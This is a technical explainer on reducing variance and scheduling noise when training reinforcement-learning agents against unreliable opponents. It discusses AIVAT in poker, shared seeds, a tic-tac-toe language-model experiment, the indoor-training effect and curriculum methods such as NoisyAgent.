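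Unlike a baseline, u can depend on the agent's action. In the running example, the developer wrote the opponent and so knows its probabilities. Let u be the payoff of the agent's move against each possible throw. Then u(what happened) cancels the result, and paper receives exactly 1 − ε in every round, including the rounds it loses. At ε = 0.9, one round per move is now enough, instead of 516. If u were only half the true payoff, a quarter of the variance would remain. If u had the wrong sign, the correction would quadruple the variance, though the average would still be right.

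In longer games, u has to estimate the value of a whole position. Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. AIVAT used a rough value function and one known strategy. The standard deviation fell from 25.96 to 8.10 chips per hand, so the same precision takes about a tenth as many hands.

Another test used a much smaller poker game in which one player called or raised at random. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.76 to 1.44 when it used only the skilled player's strategy, but only to 1.78 when it used both players' strategies. The value function u came from games between two skilled players and fitted the random player poorly. Someone who trains an agent against a noisy opponent should therefore estimate u from games with that opponent.

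Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, recall that the poker program Pluribus lost overall in a match with human professionals, but that AIVAT showed it was the better player. They also warn that the value function must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. To demonstrate this, they fitted one to the Pluribus hands to minimize the variance. All fourteen players then appeared to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss.

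Kim and Sandholm reduce the number of hands needed by up to another 43% by giving less weight to uncertain estimates, but this can introduce bias.

AIVAT is an evaluation tool, but its correction averages zero whichever action the agent takes, so a training program could also apply it to rewards. The function u could then come from earlier batches, but not from the batch it corrects. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points to a parallel in VR-MCCFR, a method for computing poker strategies, where better value estimates also lower the variance.

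### Giving competing attempts the same draws

Group-relative training compares several attempts at one task. A simulator can give all of them the same luck by starting each from the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. This requires no value function and no knowledge of the opponent's probabilities. Each attempt on its own is as random as before, so the average difference between two moves stays unbiased, as long as each group gets a new seed. The group's average reward is then a rough estimate of the baseline that Mao and colleagues use.

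Whether sharing also reduces the noise depends on the moves. If X and Y are the rewards of two attempts, then

var(X − Y) = var X + var Y − 2 cov(X, Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is positive if the same draws tend to be good for both attempts and negative if draws that help one tend to hurt the other. It is zero if the attempts use separate draws. If two attempts play identically and share their draws, X always equals Y, so the variance of the difference is 0. Group-relative training then no longer favors one of several identical attempts over the others. Sharing draws can also remove all the luck from the difference when the actions differ. If two walkers meet the same wind and one steps forward while the other steps back, their rewards always differ by 2.

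In rock-paper-scissors, scoring two different moves against the same opponent throw makes the comparison noisier. Suppose the opponent is due to throw rock, and let X be the reward for playing paper and Y the reward for playing rock. With probability ε/3 the opponent slips and throws scissors, so paper loses, rock wins and XY = −1. Against any other throw, one of the two moves ties, so XY = 0. Since Y averages 0, the covariance is −ε/3. At ε = 0.9 this is −0.3, which raises the variance of X − Y from 0.69 + 0.60 = 1.29 with independent throws to 1.89 with a shared one.

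| Slip rate ε | Variance of the difference, separate draws | Variance of the difference, shared draws | Games per move, separate draws | Games per move, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 26 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 1.89 | 516 | 756 |

Sharing can also make a whole group of attempts favor the wrong move. At ε = 0.9, the opponent throws scissors in 30% of groups when rock is due, and in those groups every attempt with rock scores higher than every attempt with paper. These errors cancel only across groups, so each batch needs many groups.

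### A tic-tac-toe experiment

In *Let LLMs Wander* (2026), software engineer Stefano Fiorucci combined shared seeds, stratification and large batches. He wanted to turn LFM2-2.6B, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, into a strong tic-tac-toe player. The opponent played a random move with a set probability, which corresponds to the slip rate, and otherwise used minimax, which searches all continuations for an optimal move. Against optimal play, the best possible result is a draw.

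The original model often chose occupied cells or answered in the wrong format, so Fiorucci first trained it on 174 games played by a larger model, GPT-5 mini, after removing the games it had lost. He then trained the model with CISPO, a method related to GRPO that also scores each game relative to its group. The model earned 1 for a win and a smaller reward for the correct format, and lost 0.1 for invalid moves.

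All games in a group started from the same example, which fixed the slip rate and had a seed that determined who moved first. For each turn, the program derived a new seed from the example's seed and the current board, so the opponent gave the same reply whenever two games reached the same board. Luck therefore didn't differ between games until the model chose different moves, which led to different boards and separate draws. The separate draws avoid the negative covariance in rock-paper-scissors. Because a tic-tac-toe board never recurs after a legal move, each game by itself was as random as it would have been without the seeds.

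Fiorucci also stratified each batch by slip rate, because the average reward fluctuated when a batch happened to contain mostly strong or mostly weak opponents. The group comparison already corrects for much of this, since it never ranks a game against a strong opponent below one against a weak opponent. Stratification more likely helps by making every update reflect play against the full range of opponents.

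When each update used a batch of fewer than 256 games, training became unstable and the model's play collapsed. Fiorucci suspects that these batches contained too few games and kinds of opponent, so the updates reinforced poor strategies that happened to work in those games.

In the first run, slip rates ranged from 20 to 70%, so the model met neither perfect nor purely random opponents. The run lasted 600 updates of 256 games each, according to the page for *LFM2-2.6B-ttt-rl*, which Fiorucci published under the username anakin87. Afterwards the model drew 85% of its games against optimal play. Most of its recurring mistakes involved forks, in which the opponent threatens to win in two places and the model can block only one.

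For the second run, Fiorucci lowered the range to 0–25%. After several attempts brought no improvement, he also raised the sampling temperature to make the model try new moves. According to anakin87's page for *LFM2-2.6B-mr-tictactoe*, the final temperature was 1.25 and the run took 400 updates. Rewards dropped at first, then rose to new highs.

| Model | Wins against random play | Draws against optimal play |
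|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B, original | 40% | 11% |
| After training on example games | 74% | 52% |
| After the first run (slip rates 20–70%) | 86% | 85% |
| After the second run (slip rates 0–25%) | 90% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 76% |

Each percentage comes from 100 games, so the 85% has a margin of error of about seven points. The model always moved first in these tests, which is easier than moving second.

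Fiorucci also tried training only against perfect opponents. The model became too defensive and failed to exploit the mistakes of random players. A perfect opponent never makes mistakes, so the model could not practice exploiting them.

An earlier version of the opponent was too predictable in another way. Fiorucci had let the AI model Claude write the minimax code, and the program chose the first free cell whenever several moves were equally good. The trained model got excellent test scores but was weak when Fiorucci played against it himself, because it had memorized the replies of one optimal player. Reusing a small number of seeds risks the same memorization, because each seed makes the opponent's replies fully predictable.

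The experiment is one practitioner's report, without controlled ablations (runs that remove one component at a time). Fiorucci shows no run without shared seeds or without stratification, so we don't know how much each contributed. The second run combined stronger opponents, a higher temperature and further training, and any of these could explain the improvement. The slip rates fell from the first run to the second, so the results are not evidence for a curriculum that raises them.

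## Training without noise and testing with it

A developer can also train an agent without noise, even if it will face noise later. A curriculum with rising noise begins this way, so it only makes sense if skills learned in a noiseless game carry over to a noisy one. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) trained some agents without noise and others with it, then tested both with noise. The agents trained without noise often scored higher. The name comes from tennis, where players may learn their strokes faster indoors than in the wind.

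### Noise in the transition probabilities

Bono and colleagues built small grid versions of three Atari games: Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In Pac-Man, the agent earns 20 points for each piece of food and 500 for finishing the game. It loses 1 point per move and 200 if a ghost catches it. The games are small enough for a program to list every state and calculate the probability of every transition. The program then adds noise to these probabilities:

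p′ᵢⱼ = (|S| pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (|S| + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the original probability that a given action leads from state i to state j, and |S| is the number of states. Each δᵢⱼ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which is 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program draws new values of δ before every game.

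Most transitions are impossible in the original game, so their p is 0. For about half of them δ is negative, so the formula gives a negative probability, which the program must correct in a way the formula does not show. If it sets these values to zero, the noise takes up about 0.4σ / (1 + 0.4σ) of the total probability, however many states there are. The game would then jump to a random state about once every 26 moves at low noise (4%) and once every 6 at high noise (17%).

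The 60 variants (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) differ in layout, noise level and the behavior of the ghost or the computer's paddle. Only some have injected noise (36, judging by how the totals add up).

The agents used lookup tables and learned by Q-learning or SARSA. SARSA replaces the term max Q(s′, a′) in the Q-learning update with Q(s′, a′) for the action that the agent actually takes next. Some agents explored by softmax, and others chose a random action with a set probability. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes and played ten test games after every ten episodes. Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents per condition.

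In the hardest Pac-Man layout, agents trained without noise beat those trained with it at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both kinds of exploration, and were still ahead at the end of training. Other Pac-Man layouts, Pong and Breakout gave similar results, though the noise-trained agents won in some games. The paper refers to "several cases" without giving a number. It reports p-values below 0.001, but with 500 agents per condition, even a small average difference can produce a p-value that low.

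### Why the wrong training game can give the better agent

With unlimited training and a suitable learning rate, an agent trained with noise and using a lookup table would find the policy with the highest average reward in the noisy game. The advantage of training without noise must therefore come from limited training.

Let J(π) be the average return of policy π in the noisy game. Let π\* be the best policy for the noisy game, π₀ the best policy for the noiseless game, and π̂ the policy that a clean-trained agent has actually learned. The agent's shortfall then has two parts:

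J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − J(π₀)] + [J(π₀) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the performance lost by training without noise when the test game has it, and the second is the performance lost by learning the noise-free game imperfectly. An agent trained with noise loses performance only through imperfect learning, but that loss may be large. Training without noise gives better performance when that loss is larger than the sum of the two brackets.

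In the running example, the first bracket is zero because the best replies are the same at every slip rate below 1. An agent can find them all in nine rounds against a noiseless cycler by trying each reply to each due move once. These replies earn 0.1 per round at ε = 0.9. An agent that instead trains at ε = 0.9 for ninety rounds, trying each reply to each due move ten times, picks the best reply only about half the time and earns about 0.03 per round.

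The Pac-Man experiment used a learning rate of 0.05 and a softmax temperature of 1.5, which probably made unlucky results especially harmful. Suppose all of an agent's estimates for a state are 0, and a random jump puts Pac-Man on a ghost. The estimate for the agent's last move drops by about 10 points. The agent then chooses that move nearly 800 times less often than one whose estimate is still 0, so it may never find out that the move was fine. In the noiseless game, only a nearby ghost can catch Pac-Man, so the agent can usually learn something about its last move from a loss.

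Bono and colleagues took these settings from earlier work. Because a constant learning rate keeps part of the noise, a lower one might have helped the noise-trained agents more than the clean-trained ones. Tuning the settings separately for each kind of agent would make the comparison fairer, as would training both for much longer to see whether the noise-trained agents eventually catch up. Agents trained for the same number of episodes may also get different amounts of experience, since random jumps can make games shorter or longer.

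The program contains every transition probability, so it could calculate the best policy for each noisy game exactly. This would show how much of each agent's shortfall comes from learning errors. *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the paper with a supplement, comes close to this by plotting the ratio of the two agents' regret, which is their shortfall from a theoretical best score. But the ratio doesn't show how large the shortfalls are, since a ratio of 2 could mean 200 and 100 points or 2 and 1.

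### Positions that only noise produces

The running example leaves out a disadvantage of clean training, which is that noise can take the game into states the agent has never seen. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, a video about the paper, Bono and Madan (2025) compare such an agent to a tennis player who practices only the forehand indoors and then needs the backhand outdoors.

A simple model shows how this disadvantage weighs against the benefit of cleaner estimates. Suppose only noise can produce a share q of the positions in the test, and all positions are worth the same. A clean-trained agent earns nothing in these positions but plays perfectly in the rest. A noise-trained agent earns a fraction f of the best possible score everywhere. The clean-trained agent is ahead as long as

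1 − q > f

The less training an agent gets, the more it benefits from training without noise. After the ninety noisy rounds described above, f is about 0.3, so clean training does better than noisy training unless q, the share of play spent in noise-only positions, exceeds about 70%. With 516 tries of each reply, f rises to about 0.98, and clean training does worse once q exceeds 2%.

To test this explanation, Bono and colleagues recorded which state-action pairs each kind of agent had tried and calculated D, the share of pairs that only one kind had tried. D was close to zero in one Pac-Man game that the clean-trained agents won and large in another that the noise-trained agents won. Across all the Pac-Man games with injected noise, D was higher on average where the noise-trained agents won, and the same was true of Pong.

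The paper also reports positive rank correlations between D and the gap in reward, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. It defines this gap as the clean-trained agents' reward minus the noise-trained agents' reward. By that definition, clean-trained agents did relatively better when the two kinds of agent had explored different things, which contradicts the comparison of averages. The contradiction is probably due to a misprint, since Bono and colleagues' preprint gives the same two correlations but defines the gap the other way round, which resolves it.

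Even with its sign corrected, the correlation is weak evidence. A correlation of 0.26 needs about 115 independent data points to reach the reported p < 0.005, but there are only 18 Pong variants, or 72 combinations if each algorithm and type of exploration counts separately. The analysis must therefore have used several related results from the same games, which makes the p-value too low. The explanation concerns pairs that only the noise-trained agents tried, but D also includes pairs that only the clean-trained agents tried. It gives every pair equal weight too, although an agent may need some of them in every game and others almost never.

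### Random jumps are an easy kind of noise

The injected noise is very different from an opponent's slips. In the "noise-free" game, Pac-Man's moves have deterministic results, but the standard ghost already picks each legal move with equal probability. In the terms of the running example, its slip rate is already 1. Its only regularity is that it moves one step at a time and cannot pass through walls. The injected noise breaks this rule for both the ghost and Pac-Man, so either can land in a far corner of the grid in a single move.

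Such jumps may change the best policy very little. Suppose that with probability x the next state is a random draw from all states, whatever the agent does. This is roughly what the injected noise amounts to over many games. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − x) Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γx V̄

T gives the original transition probabilities, V(s′) is the value of state s′ under the best policy, the sum runs over all next states s′, and V̄ is the average value of all states. Because the last term is the same for every action, the noisy game has the same best policy as a noiseless game with a discount factor of γ(1 − x) and a fixed bonus for every move. Bono and colleagues used γ = 0.9, so the discount factor falls to about 0.87 at low noise and 0.75 at high noise.

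On a small grid, an agent that gives somewhat less weight to later rewards will often choose the same moves. If so, an agent trained without noise loses little by having learned a different game from the one it is tested on, except in positions it has never seen. An opponent's mistakes can matter more. In chess, for instance, they can make it worth setting a trap that would be pointless against perfect play.

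### Ghosts and paddles with different habits

Other variants change how the ghost or the computer's paddle behaves, which is closer to changing an opponent's strategy. A *teleporting ghost* tries a random direction with probability 0.2 or 0.5 and jumps to a random position if a wall is in the way. The rest of the time, it moves like the standard ghost. In tests against the teleporting ghost, agents trained against the standard ghost still outperformed agents trained against the teleporting one.

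The paper also describes a *following ghost*, which makes the move that brings it closest to Pac-Man with probability 0.3 or 0.6 and otherwise picks one of its other legal moves. The name is misleading at 0.3, because in a corridor, where the ghost can only move forward or back, it would move away from Pac-Man 70% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about this ghost. One figure labels it as following Pac-Man, but the caption describes a ghost that prefers a fixed direction, such as right. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025), a news article about the research, mentions ghosts that were more likely to move up and down than sideways. Clean-trained agents did better against these ghosts too.

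The Pong variants are the most relevant to noisy opponents. The *following paddle* tracks the ball with probability p and otherwise moves at random, so its slip rate is 1 − p. The paper uses p = 0.6 and p = 0.3, which correspond to slip rates of 0.4 and 0.7. The *random paddle* has a slip rate of 1. Agents trained against one kind of paddle and tested against the other did slightly better than agents trained and tested against the same kind.

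The paper is inconsistent about which paddle was used in training. According to the text, the successful agents trained against the random paddle and then faced the following one. The figure's heading and caption give the opposite order. In the preprint's supplement, most captions match the figure but one matches the text. If the figure is right, agents benefited from training against a more regular opponent before meeting a random one, which would support a curriculum with rising noise. If the text is right, training against a random opponent prepared agents for a more competent one, which would support the reverse order.

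### Does the effect hold for neural networks?

Bono found the effect before the paper, in her master's thesis, *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). She compared lookup tables with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate Q, on noisy versions of Pac-Man. She reports that agents trained without noise did better than agents trained on the noisy game.

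The preprint's supplement has a larger DQN experiment, with 50 agents per condition and 10,000 training episodes. Bono and colleagues write that the results agree with those for lookup tables, but they show only learning curves, and only for Pac-Man. The published paper refers to this experiment but still lists deep reinforcement learning as an open question. Some details of the games are also uncertain, because the supplement gives the reward for food as 10 points and the penalty for being caught as 500, while the main text gives 20 and 200.

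No independent replication appears to exist yet. The best contrary evidence is older and comes from simulated robots. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks with PPO, a policy-gradient method, for 4 million steps. They tested observation noise, action noise (errors in the motor commands) and environment noise, which changed physical properties such as mass, friction and wind at every step.

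The table shows the average return of a simulated walking robot over twelve training runs per condition and twenty test episodes per run. The noise-trained agents always trained at a noise strength of 0.2.

| Kind of noise | Clean-trained, tested at 0.2 | Noise-trained, tested at 0.2 | Clean-trained, tested at 0.4 | Noise-trained, tested at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2,522 | 3,036 | 938 | 1,304 |
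| Action | 2,096 | 3,044 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Environment | 3,134 | 3,225 | 2,529 | 2,660 |

Training with noise clearly helped against observation and action noise, even when the test noise was twice as strong, and it barely reduced performance in tests without noise. Against environment noise, clean training did about as well as noise training, since the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, but there was no indoor-training effect. Environment noise is the closest of the three to an opponent's slips, because it changes the result of an action without affecting what the agent sees or does.

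One plausible reason for these differences is that observation and action noise change the best policy more. A robot with unreliable readings should react less sharply to each one, and a robot with imprecise motors should keep a larger safety margin. Training without noise doesn't reward either behavior. The long training also matters. PPO averages over thousands of steps before each policy update, so luck was more likely to average out for the noise-trained agents than for an agent in the Pac-Man experiment.

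Noise during training can still prevent a neural network from learning the task. Zhao and colleagues also trained agents with observation noise on four other robots and scored them over a range of test noise. When tested with observation noise, agents trained with it scored higher than agents trained without noise on a running robot called HalfCheetah (1,787 versus 1,030) and about the same on a one-legged hopper. But they scored much lower on a robot that balances a pole (54 versus 130) and on one that balances two linked poles (161 versus 923).

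*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with observation noise only in training or only in testing. Agents that had noise only in training achieved less of an additional goal than agents trained and tested without noise. The results cannot show which order is better, because the noise was more than twice as strong in the training-only condition as in the test-only one.

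For language models, the evidence favors training with noise. Chen and colleagues trained agents with ambiguous user instructions and faulty feedback from tools. These agents did better than agents from standard training, whether or not the test included noise. As with observation noise, an agent can learn to handle these disturbances, for example by recovering from a failed step. How the noise was added also mattered. On four measures, the full method scored between 21.5 and 35, while training without noise scored between 16 and 33. When Chen and colleagues kept the noise but removed the method's control over how to inject it, the scores fell to between 13.25 and 24, lower on every measure than training without noise.

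## Raising the noise in steps

A curriculum with rising noise starts in the noiseless game, where an agent needs less experience to learn which actions work, and then moves to the noisy game. It is worth using only if it trains better agents than either training with full noise from the start or training without noise throughout. Bono and colleagues found that training without noise can be the better preparation for a noisy test.

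A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Set the slip rate ε to 0 and train the agent for a block of episodes.
2. Measure how well the agent plays.
3. If the result meets a set condition, raise ε by one step. Otherwise leave it unchanged or lower it.
4. Train for another block. A fixed share of its episodes still has ε = 0, and the rest use the current ε.
5. Go back to step 2 until ε reaches the level of the final test, and spend the remaining training there.

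A fixed schedule leaves out the measurement.

### Schedules set in advance

*Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* divides a schedule into two functions. The *progression function* gives a complexity c between 0 and 1 for each time step t, and the *mapping function* turns c into a task. The simplest progression is a straight line:

c = min(t / tₑ, 1)

Here tₑ is the time when the agent reaches the final task. For a noisy opponent, the simplest mapping is ε = c · εₘₐₓ, where εₘₐₓ is the slip rate in the final test.

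The paper also proposes an exponential progression:

c = (exp(αt / tₑ) − 1) / (exp(α) − 1), with α = 1/s

The parameter s sets the shape of the curve. According to the paper, positive values of s give a steep start and a slow finish, but the printed formula does the opposite. With s = 0.2, c is only 0.08 halfway to tₑ. A steep start requires α = −1/s, which gives 0.92 at the same point. In the experiments with this progression, tₑ was at 80% of the training time, which left the last fifth for the final task.

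Noise schedules of this kind are common in robotics. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training a four-legged robot with all injected noise multiplied by a factor that rises from 0 to 1. A second factor controls the reward curriculum. Training worked better when the noise factor had its own schedule and rose more slowly than the reward factor.

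The same increase in ε adds more difficulty when ε is already high. *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* says that equal steps in c should ideally add equal learning time. In the running example, telling the best reply from the tying one takes 5 games per move at ε = 0.3, 26 at 0.6 and 516 at 0.9, so a schedule with these three levels puts nearly all of the difficulty in the last step. For four steps of equal difficulty, ε would be about 0.80, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. The paper reports that the exact mapping matters little if the schedule adapts to the agent's performance.

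### Schedules that wait for the agent

The best-known success threshold comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's report on a robot hand that learned in simulation. Its algorithm, automatic domain randomization, varied properties of the simulated world, such as friction and the size of the cube. The algorithm widened a property's range when the policy succeeded often enough at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy failed too often there.

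A threshold can also control an adversary's strength. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) is mainly about adversaries that become more rational, but it includes a comparison method in which the adversary's maximum force starts near zero and rises only once the robot's performance passes a threshold. An earlier method raised the maximum force linearly.

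The agent's score is a poor trigger for raising the noise, because the highest achievable score falls as the noise increases. In the running example, perfect play earns 1 − ε per round, so no agent can average 0.5 once ε exceeds 0.5. A curriculum that required an average of 0.5 would stall there, even if the agent had nothing left to learn. A threshold of 0.09 is attainable at ε = 0.9, but it would also let an agent leave the noiseless stage after learning almost nothing.

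The adaptive rule in *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* has the same weakness if the return serves as its measure of performance. The rule uses the model of a box that slides across a plane and slows down as the agent improves:

speed ← speed − m g (pₜ − pₜ₋ᵢ) / i

Here pₜ is the agent's performance at time t, i is the length of the interval over which the rule measures improvement, and m and g are the box's mass and gravity. The speed stays between 0 and 1, and complexity is 1 minus the speed. If performance drops, the friction becomes negative, the box speeds up, and the tasks become easier on average. This is deliberate, because an agent stuck on tasks that are too hard could lose what it has learned. But a rise in ε lowers the return of even a perfect agent, so the rule would then make the game easier again.

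The developer could divide the agent's score by 1 − ε, the best possible score, but measuring the agent's score accurately takes many rounds. Suppose the trigger has to distinguish an agent that earns 0.09 per round at ε = 0.9 from one that earns the maximum of 0.10. Just reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 6,900 rounds, while finding all the best replies from scratch takes about 4,600.

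Testing the agent under fixed conditions takes less compute. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) raises the difficulty when the agent's win rate against one fixed, rule-based policy exceeds a threshold. Each opponent in the training pool has a difficulty equal to its own win rate against that same policy. The program samples opponents from a bell curve around the current difficulty, so the agent still faces some easier ones.

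In the running example, the fixed test could be three noiseless rounds, one for each due move. These would show with certainty whether the agent has all the right replies. In a richer game, a noiseless test would miss weaknesses in positions that arise only with noise.

### What a clean start is worth

Suppose an agent has ninety rounds to prepare for an opponent with ε = 0.9. If it spends them all at that noise level, it picks the best reply only about half the time. If it instead spends the first thirty rounds against a noiseless opponent, ten for each due move, it tries each reply once and then repeats the winning one. For each due move, the winning reply ends this stage with eight wins and a total of 8 points.

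When ε jumps to 0.9, this reply wins 40% of its rounds and loses 30%. An agent that keeps plain averages will stay with the reply until its total drops below 0, because the tying reply has an average of 0. For a total that starts at k points, the chance of ever dropping below 0 is

(0.3 / 0.4)ᵏ⁺¹

With k = 8, this is 7.5%. With only one clean win it is 56%, so a very short clean stage gives little protection.

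The best replies here are the same at every noise level, so the intermediate levels add nothing and the agent can go straight from 0 to 0.9. Once it has found those replies, further learning at high noise can't improve its play and may worsen it. The noisy stages are useful in games where noise changes the best policy or creates positions the agent must learn to handle.

With a constant learning rate, even a long clean stage gives only temporary protection. At η = 0.1, the estimate for the best reply starts near 1 and moves toward 0.1 as the agent plays against the noisy opponent, averaging 0.11 after forty plays. By then, the clean start makes almost no difference. If the agent keeps trying both moves, it ranks the best one below the tying one about 35% of the time, as in the earlier step-size calculation.

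One remedy is to lower the learning rate as the noise rises. The developers who trained the Solo12 robot similarly made the policy updates more conservative when they introduced rough terrain near the end of training, so that the robot would not forget how to walk on flat ground.

Another remedy is to keep some rounds noiseless. If half are noiseless and the agent does not observe which ones, its opponent has an effective slip rate of 0.45 instead of 0.9. The agent then needs 11 games per move instead of 516. At η = 0.1, it ranks the best move below the tying one about 0.5% of the time instead of 35%. However, the agent learns the best response to the mixture, which would be the wrong policy in a game where the opponent's slips change the best move.

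### NoisyAgent: unreliable users and tools

No published experiment appears to compare opponents with rising and fixed slip rates over the same number of games. The closest recent evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used a method called NoisyAgent to train two language models that handle customer requests, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

NoisyAgent adds noise to both simulated users and tools. Users may be ambiguous, contradict themselves or include irrelevant details, but the underlying task stays the same. Tools may fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant output. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, generates the noise.

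As described earlier, the model attempts each task both with and without noise, and the algorithm computes advantages separately for the two kinds. Training begins with clean attempts only. The trigger for more noise is the gap between two success rates:

Δ = success rate in clean attempts − success rate in noisy attempts

When Δ for one type of noise falls below 0.05, the program makes that noise more severe and adds it to a larger share of the attempts, up to 50%. Δ cannot trigger the first step, because there are no noisy attempts yet. The paper's appendix says that the noisy share rises when performance levels off, but gives no separate rule for the start.

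Chen and colleagues tested the contribution of each component on food-delivery tasks with Qwen3-8B. The scores are average success rates in percent.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Fixed noise severity, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise on every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

Keeping clean attempts mattered most. Without them, the score in the noisy test fell by 8.25 points, whereas the schedule added only 1.5 points. Mixing clean attempts with noisy ones of constant severity would have given most of the benefit.

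The gain from the schedule may also be due to chance. All the success rates are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 100 tasks with four attempts each. If so, the 1.5-point gain is six more successes in 400 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. The 8.25-point loss is about three standard errors.

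It is less clear why adding noise to every attempt did so much damage. That version also removed the 50% limit and the separate calculation of advantages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clean attempts. Another possible reason is that the training program discards any task on which all attempts get the same reward. If noise makes every attempt at a hard task fail, the model learns nothing from that task, whereas a few clean successes would keep it in use.

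The trigger can raise the noise too early, because a small gap between clean and noisy success rates can mean either that the model copes well with noise or that it fails most tasks anyway. Before any training, Qwen3-8B solved 13.75% of the clean delivery tasks and 11.75% of the noisy ones, a gap of 2 points. Its gap was below the 5-point threshold in four of the six test domains. If the training noise was similar, the model already met the condition for raising it before training began. Requiring a minimum success rate in clean attempts as well would prevent this.

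The measured gap also varies by chance. The paper's main text gives 32 tasks per batch with 64 attempts each, while the appendix gives 16 tasks with 32 attempts each. At a success rate of 20% and with half the attempts noisy, the standard error of the gap in one batch is up to 1.8 percentage points for the larger batch and 3.5 for the smaller. Chen and colleagues do not say how many batches they use for each measurement. If they use only one, the noise may sometimes rise too early. Requiring several successive results below the threshold, as StratFormer's training did with its prediction error, would make this less likely.

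Unlike opponents, users and tools don't try to make the agent fail, and the agent can often recover from their errors by asking again or repeating a call. On noisy retail tasks, the NoisyAgent model was more efficient, making 11.4 tool calls per task compared with 13.7 for a model trained only on clean tasks. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that only the NoisyAgent model solved, the untrained model had gathered all the necessary information but failed to take the final action.

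In rock-paper-scissors, an agent cannot recover a round it loses because the opponent slipped. The best reply wins every clean round but only 1 − 2ε/3 of the noisy ones, so even a perfect agent has a gap of 2ε/3, which reaches 0.05 at ε = 0.075. NoisyAgent's trigger would stop raising the noise at that point, however well the agent played. An agent that moved at random would win a third of its rounds with or without noise, so its gap would be zero and the trigger would keep raising the noise to the highest level. To use this trigger against a noisy opponent, a developer would have to subtract the perfect agent's gap from the measured one.

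### Random starting positions in a penalty shootout

An older experiment has an actual opponent, but the randomness comes from outside that opponent. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained pairs of simulated robots in contests such as sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout, where one robot tries to kick a ball through a goal while the other defends it.

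The kicker never learned to kick when the positions of the ball and the robots varied widely from the start. With no variation, it learned to kick but overfitted to one ball position. Bansal and colleagues then started with a little variation and increased it gradually. They report that this worked well in all their contests, but they do not give the schedule or the number of training runs.

This is a stronger result for a curriculum than NoisyAgent's 1.5 points, since the kicker failed completely without one. But the kicker could see where the ball was and adjust, whereas an agent can't see an opponent's slip until it happens. Varying the ball's position broadens the task without necessarily making the result of a kick less predictable.

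Bansal and colleagues suggest that full variation gave the agents too much to explore at first. A kicker that rarely reaches the ball never scores, and without goals it has little to learn from. False learning signals are a less likely explanation, because each round of training used 409,600 time steps of experience, enough to average out much of the luck.

The shootout also had a second curriculum, in which rewards for simple progress, such as approaching the ball, faded to zero over the first 1,000 rounds of training. With full variation from the start, the kicker may not have learned enough before these rewards ended. If so, fading them more slowly might have helped as much as increasing the variation gradually did.

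Results from a simulated power grid are less favorable. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, compared a curriculum agent, which started with easier settings, to a baseline agent. The curriculum agent did better at first, but its score dropped quickly once the final difficulty level began, and it finished near the baseline's score. Some drop is normal when a task gets harder, so the final score is the better comparison.

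When the grid also had an opponent, the curriculum did not visibly improve validation results, but it cut training time by about half, from 87–124 minutes to 46–60. Without an opponent, it cut training time by about 15 to 20%. These reductions are in computing time, so the agent did not necessarily learn from fewer steps.

### Does the order matter, or only the amount of noise?

A curriculum that rises from ε = 0 to 0.9 has less noise on average than constant training at 0.9. If it produces a better agent, the reason could be the order of the noise levels or the lower average. To tell these apart, an experiment would need a third group that trains on the same noise levels in random order.

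In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) used this kind of control in image classification. They trained more than 25,000 neural networks. In each curriculum, the set of training images grew over time, starting with the easiest images, the hardest or a random selection. They also tried 180 rates of growth.

With ordinary training times and correct labels, no order of training examples was significantly better than standard training. Many individual curricula beat the average standard run, but so did the best of the 540 standard runs that Wu and colleagues trained to make the comparison fair. A developer who tries twenty noise schedules and reports the best one needs to make a similar comparison.

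Starting with easy images helped when training was short. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, it made no difference with 17,600 training steps, helped with 1,760, and helped more with 352. Starting with hard images did not help. At 352 steps, even a random order did better than standard training, so part of the benefit came from starting with a small set of images.

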